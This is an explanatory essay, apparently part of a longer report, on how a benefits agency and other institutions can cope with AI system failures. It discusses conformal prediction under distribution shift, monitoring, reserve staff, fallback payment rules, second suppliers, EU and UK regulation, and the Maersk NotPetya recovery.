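α is the share of misses the agency will accept. With 99 past claims and α at 10%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 50, a claimant with an estimate of 640 gets a range of 590 to 690. A claimant with an estimate of 30 gets a range of -20 to 80. Because that range includes zero, it doesn't establish whether the claimant is entitled to anything, so the software passes the claim to a caseworker.

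The range will contain the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − α. This holds even if the software is poor, though the ranges will then be wide. The guarantee works because, if the new claim is just like the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest.

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, the condition that the new case could just as well have been one of the old ones. Distribution shift breaks this condition. In a recession, the new errors tend to be larger than the old ones, so more than 10% of them exceed q. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls violations of exchangeability "all too common". In medical imaging, *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that a change in how common each diagnosis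 was could break the guarantee by itself. Engineers can restore the guarantee by collecting new cases with known answers, but a benefits agency has few of those at the start of a crisis.

The guarantee also holds only on average. Suppose the ranges are right for 90.6% of people with steady pay and 40% of people with irregular incomes. If 1% of claimants have irregular incomes, the ranges are right for 90% of claimants overall, as guaranteed. If that share rises to 40%, the overall figure drops to 70%.

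### What happens under severe shift

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 ways of producing ranges meant to contain the right answer 95% of the time, using seven sets of engineering data. Under familiar conditions, the ranges from the conformal methods contained the right answer at least 94.6% of the time on every set. When conditions shifted severely, the average rate for the 11 methods that always give an answer fell to between 40% and 75%.

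In one test, several methods learned to predict how much heat buildings need from examples with glazing of up to 25%. For buildings with 40% glazing, two of the methods still predicted the 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre they had learned for 25% glazing, but the real average was 25.4. Their prediction ranges did not shift either, so they contained the correct value in only 2% to 4% of cases.

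The twelfth method gives extra weight to old cases that resemble the new ones, and abstains when it has too few of them. Its ranges were right close to 95% of the time on most of the cases it answered, but it abstained on 85% of cases when the new ones differed greatly from the old ones. On a test with concrete older than any in its data, it answered 3% of the cases, and its ranges were right for only 67% of those.

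These are engineering measurements, so the percentages may not carry over to benefit claims. Abstaining prevents wrong decisions, but a system that abstained on 85% of the 300,000 claims in the recession month would send 255,000 to 50 caseworkers, who would need more than four years to decide them.

Better mathematics can't remove this difficulty entirely, because a guarantee covering every possible shift needs either assumptions about the shift or permission to abstain (*Learning When to Stop*, 2026). Systems built on language models have the same problem. In *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), several such systems were allowed to abstain to keep their error rate below 10% under shift. On average they answered between 33% and 60% of cases, but still exceeded the limit in three to six of 27 tests.

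A separate detector can flag unfamiliar inputs, but unfamiliar inputs aren't always difficult. For example, a scan from a new machine can look strange and still be easy to read. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) found that the models best at detecting unusual fetal ultrasound images were worse at choosing which images to leave to a doctor.

### Monitoring and approvals that expire

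Monitoring means checking a system's inputs and decisions for as long as it is in use. Detecting a change is easier than telling whether it will make the system fail. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on records from before February 2020 and tested them on records from after July, when COVID-19 had disrupted trade. Each model gave a set of possible answers that was supposed to include the right one 90% of the time. The share of sets that did so fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another. Standard detectors picked up the shift in all eight tasks but gave almost no indication of which models would fail.

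Lee found that a model's reliance on its single most important input was a better warning sign. In two of the worst failures, the model relied mainly on the sales document number, which is different for each new document. A benefits agency could check for this kind of reliance before deploying a model. However, the sign worked well for one family of models and poorly for others, and Lee chose the warning threshold using the same eight tasks on which the sign was tested.

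Repairs also had mixed results. Retraining every three months raised coverage by 19 percentage points on one of the three worst tasks, but only from 0% to 2% on another. A method that widens its list of answers after each miss restored much of the coverage, but on one task it did so by listing 74% to 89% of the 459 possible answers, too many to help someone who has to choose one.

The surest check is still to have people decide a random sample of claims themselves. If the benefits software gets 3% of claims wrong, a sample of 2,000 should contain about 60 errors, give or take 15. If the rate doubles, there should be about 120, which the agency would notice in the first month. But only 20 claims in the sample will come from people with irregular incomes. If the error rate for that group rises from 30% to 40%, the expected number of errors rises only from six to eight, a difference often produced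 by chance. If the agency instead drew 400 of the 2,000 claims from this group, the expected number would rise from 120 to 160, at no extra cost.

An approval that expires gives somebody a reason to act on these results. The approval might last for a year, or until Parliament changes the law or monthly claims double. The system must then stop unless an official signs a renewal, so it can't keep running by default. US agencies have long approved the security of their computer systems in a similar way, often for three years at a time. They have been moving towards continuous checks because a three-year-old approval is weak evidence that a system is secure today.

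An expiry date is a weak safeguard when an agency can't do without the system, because the official will probably sign the renewal. For the date to be effective, the agency needs a working fallback.

### Staff who can take over

The benefits agency could keep enough caseworkers to survive a six-month outage. If it wants the backlog to stay below 100,000 claims, the number it needs is

N = (c − B / t) / r

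where c is the number of claims received each month, B the largest acceptable backlog, t the length of the outage in months and r the number of claims each person decides in a month. This gives (100,000 − 100,000 / 6) / 100, or about 833 caseworkers. If the agency is back to full capacity after six months, nobody waits longer than the one month that claimants can bear.

That is 783 more people than the agency has now. At an invented 40,000 a year each, they would cost about 31 million a year and have nothing to do in most years. If they worked in other departments and came back to practise for one week every quarter, the practice would take up the equivalent of about 60 full-time posts, or 2.4 million a year. This works only if the other departments can put off the work of 783 people during an outage. If the returning caseworkers were out of practice and decided 80 claims a month each instead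 of 100, the agency would need about 980 of them instead of 783, as well as its current 50.

Evidence from aviation suggests that caseworkers should practise judging difficult claims. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Most still handled the controls well, even though they seldom flew by hand. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. A drill in which caseworkers process easy claims quickly may therefore leave out the skill they are most likely to have lost.

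Research on resuscitation training offers some guidance on how often to practise. A systematic review by Yang and colleagues (2012) found that skills had declined within six months to a year, and that they declined faster than knowledge. A quarterly drill is a reasonable starting point, but reading a claim is different from responding to a physical emergency, so the agency should measure how its own staff perform and adjust the schedule accordingly.

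Armed forces sometimes bring back a skill they have dropped. The US Naval Academy began teaching navigation by the stars again in 2015, after a gap of about a decade, partly because an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. The academy could resume teaching it because the method was in books and some officers still knew it.

Drills also measure recovery time, but they can easily make it look shorter than it would be in a real failure. This happens if managers announce the date months ahead, pick a quiet week and leave the case records running on the system that has supposedly failed.

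### Paying first and checking later

A cheaper fallback is to pay claims by a simple rule. The agency could pay a flat 500 a month to everyone who proves their identity and declares low savings, then check the claims once the system is back. Payments could start within days, and the fallback would cost almost nothing until an outage occurred.

The rule could be expensive during an outage. If 100,000 people apply each month and all receive monthly payments until the end of month six, the agency makes 2.1 million payments. If 15% of applicants aren't entitled to anything, 315,000 of these payments are mistakes, worth 157.5 million. That equals about five years' pay for the 783 idle caseworkers, so the rule costs less than keeping them if outages this long happen less than once every five years. Recovering some of the money would reduce the rule's cost further.

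Caseworkers on loan to other departments would cost much less than either option over the long run. The agency could sensibly use the flat payment only until the caseworkers return. If their return takes a month, the mistaken payments would total 7.5 million.

Paying applicants before checking their eligibility delays the checks but doesn't remove the need for them, as Michigan found after 2020. Word can also spread that nobody is checking, so the 15% figure may be too low. An honest applicant who turns out not to qualify could owe 3,000 after six months and may already have spent it on rent. A flat sum is also too little for large families.

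The rule works only because officials can correct a payment later. They can't provisionally diagnose a patient or provisionally return a child to a dangerous home.

### Second suppliers and second methods

An agency with a second AI supplier can switch when the first one fails. This works well against bankruptcy or a broken contract, but less well when the same problem affects both suppliers, as customers found when three AI services were down together in September 2026. It is also expensive. At the invented prices used earlier, a second system would cost the agency 30 million to prepare and 8 million a year to run.

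Engineers have known for decades that separately built software can fail together. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of the same program, then ran each one on a million test cases. The versions rarely failed, but they failed on the same cases far more often than if their failures had been independent, because different programmers had found the same parts of the problem hard.

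A second system that works differently from the first should share fewer of its weaknesses, which is one reason weather centres still run physics-based models beside AI. For a benefits agency, the natural second system is an ordinary program that applies the written law to straightforward claims. It needs no training data, so a recession can't make it out of date, although someone has to update it when the law changes.

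Such a program could also reduce the number of caseworkers needed. If it could decide 70% of claims, about 250 caseworkers could handle the remaining 30,000 claims a month during a six-month outage, with no one waiting more than a month. Without the program, keeping waits that short would take 833 caseworkers. The program and the learned system must not share a hosting company or case records, or one fault could stop both.

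The agency can run the program every day alongside its AI and track how often the two disagree. A sudden rise in disagreements means something has changed, and daily use keeps the program in working order.

### Control over upkeep

An institution can protect itself against its suppliers by being able to maintain its AI system itself. To do this, it must employ engineers and have the right to run the model on its own computers. It should also store the training data, the code that connects the model to other records, the cut-offs and the reasons for them, and a set of test claims with known answers. The model alone would be of little use, since most of a mature system is the code around it.

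An agency can test its stored copy of the system by giving it to engineers who have never worked on that system. They try to rebuild it on clean computers in another building and run last month's claims through it. If the results match, the agency has measured how long recovery takes. If they don't, it has probably discovered, before a real failure, something that only one employee knew.

An *exit plan* is for when the supplier relationship ends. It specifies a replacement, how the data will move and who will keep the old system running in the meantime. If nobody has tested the plan, its estimate of how long this would take is only a guess.

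The main weakness is staffing, because governments compete with AI companies for the same engineers. Agencies could save money by sharing a team, but they would then all depend on the same few maintainers, which is what makes outside suppliers risky. A stored copy also doesn't help when the original fails because the world has changed, since the copy makes the same mistakes.

### Limits on delegation

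Institutions can also keep people in charge of some decisions. Sharma and Pursiainen describe four arrangements for critical infrastructure. Software acts alone where people would be too slow. For predictive maintenance, it acts while a supervisor watches and can interrupt. A person must approve each high-consequence step, such as restoring service after a failure. In a crisis, people set the goals and limits within which the software works. Sharma and Pursiainen expect operators to switch between these arrangements as conditions change.

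This proposal is difficult to put into practice because the person who must approve each step may have only forty seconds to do it. Moving to closer human control in a crisis also requires more trained people when they are scarcest.

A limit on automation could be based on dependence rather than on how harmful a wrong decision is. The benefits agency could let software decide claims only up to the point where its remaining staff could cope without the software. If the agency employed caseworkers only for deciding claims, it would need to keep 833 of them, and the software could take over about 17% of the work. With the rule-based program as a fallback, the software could take over about 75%. The agency gives up savings under a limit, which makes it easy for a later government to raise the limit in a year when nothing has gone wrong.

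### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people with the right training and authority can oversee them, as Sharma and Pursiainen explain. High-risk uses include deciding who gets public benefits, scoring people's credit and controlling the safety of electricity or water supplies. Makers must also monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't forbid fully automated decisions.

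Shortly before these duties were due to apply to such uses in August 2026, the EU postponed them by 16 months, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* gives a later date for AI built into products such as machinery and lifts. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

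| Rule | Whom it binds | Relevant duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses | Makers and users of the systems | Human oversight, monitoring, incident reports | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products | Makers and users of the systems | The same | 2 August 2028 |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Tested exit plans for technology services behind critical functions | 17 January 2025 |
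| UK critical third parties regime | Suppliers to finance that the Treasury designates | Resilience tests, incident reports, plans for ending a service | 1 January 2025 |
| US memorandum M-25-22 on buying AI | Federal agencies | Contract terms against lock-in | New tenders from autumn 2025 |

The AI Act's oversight duties are mainly meant to catch wrong decisions. The Act mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, but a benefits agency could comply even if nobody there could do the work without the software.

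DORA comes closer to dealing with dependence by requiring banks to be able to leave a technology supplier without disrupting their business, and to have contracts that provide for a transition period. A bank's exit plan can still fail if the replacement supplier rents computers from the same cloud company as the old one. Firms must also consider that kind of concentration under DORA, but one bank can't see how many others have named the same replacement.

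British regulators can see more of this because they can oversee a supplier whose failure could threaten the whole financial system, once the Treasury has designated it. Banks remain responsible for their own services, including the limits on disruption described at the start.

The American memorandum tells agencies to seek contracts that let them move their data and models, pass on knowledge to a new supplier and know what they will pay. These terms would lower the agency's 30 million switching cost. They don't require the agency to practise switching or ensure that a competing supplier exists.

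DORA and the British regime cover only finance. A hospital or benefits office can depend on a supplier as much as a bank does, but neither regime requires it to plan for losing that supplier.

### Resilience across society

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) divide resilience into resisting a shock, keeping essential functions going during it, recovering afterwards and adapting to reduce future harm. They describe current resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested". Organisations have fairly mature procedures for responding to cyberattacks, for example, but there is little evidence on how most measures perform against AI failures.

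One of their examples shows why it may not be enough for each institution to have its own plan. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because airline staff couldn't get to work by road or rail. The benefits agency's 783 returning caseworkers would need trains too, and perhaps schools for their children.

AI can also help societies recover. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that it can improve disaster forecasts, find security flaws before attackers do and convert old, vulnerable programs into safer ones. Converting old programs could shorten the kind of emergency reprogramming that delayed American unemployment benefits in 2020. But attackers can use the same tools to find flaws, and nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

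Measures that mostly benefit people other than the funder get little money. An agency that keeps spare caseworkers whom neighbouring agencies can borrow pays their whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. Bengio and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has offered grants totalling up to £4 million for protecting societal systems, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes AI resilience, but it didn't specify in that pledge how much would go to resilience.

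Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, warn that "resilience" can become a buzzword that shifts responsibility to the people who have to live with a technology. They propose judging companies by how their products affect society's ability to cope. Under their approach, a company adds to society's vulnerability by spreading its AI through critical infrastructure, and reduces it by giving customers good tools for detecting and stopping failures. They tried the method on Microsoft's public documents, which are better evidence of what the company promises than of what happens in an outage.

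### Safeguards in real failures

The shipping company Maersk had to rely on both stored copies and manual work in June 2017, when malicious software called NotPetya destroyed much of its computer network. According to Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018), Maersk had about 150 copies of the servers that controlled access to its systems. The copies constantly updated one another, and the company assumed they wouldn't all fail together. The attack wiped out every copy except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected. Staff carried it to England and used it to rebuild the network.

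Maersk's chairman later said that employees working by hand had kept the loss of business to about 20% during the ten days of rebuilding, though this is the company's own figure. Like the staff of the Irish hospitals, these employees knew the work because they did it every day.

| Safeguard | Real failure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Stored copies | Maersk, 2017 | Connected copies failed together, and a disconnected one survived |
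| Staff who can take over | Maersk, 2017; Irish hospitals, 2021 | Essential work continued at reduced capacity |
| Paying first, checking later | Michigan, 2020 | Money arrived quickly, followed by years of checks |
| Several suppliers | AI outages, September 2026 | Three of the obvious alternatives failed at overlapping times |

The evidence for the other safeguards is weaker. Lee's models ran on real pandemic data, but in a replay where nobody acted on their answers. Michigan's earlier fraud scandal shows the harm done when no human checks a system's decisions, but not how well a particular kind of monitoring would have worked. OpenAI threatened to cut off Cursor, which would have tested an exit plan, but it didn't carry out the threat.
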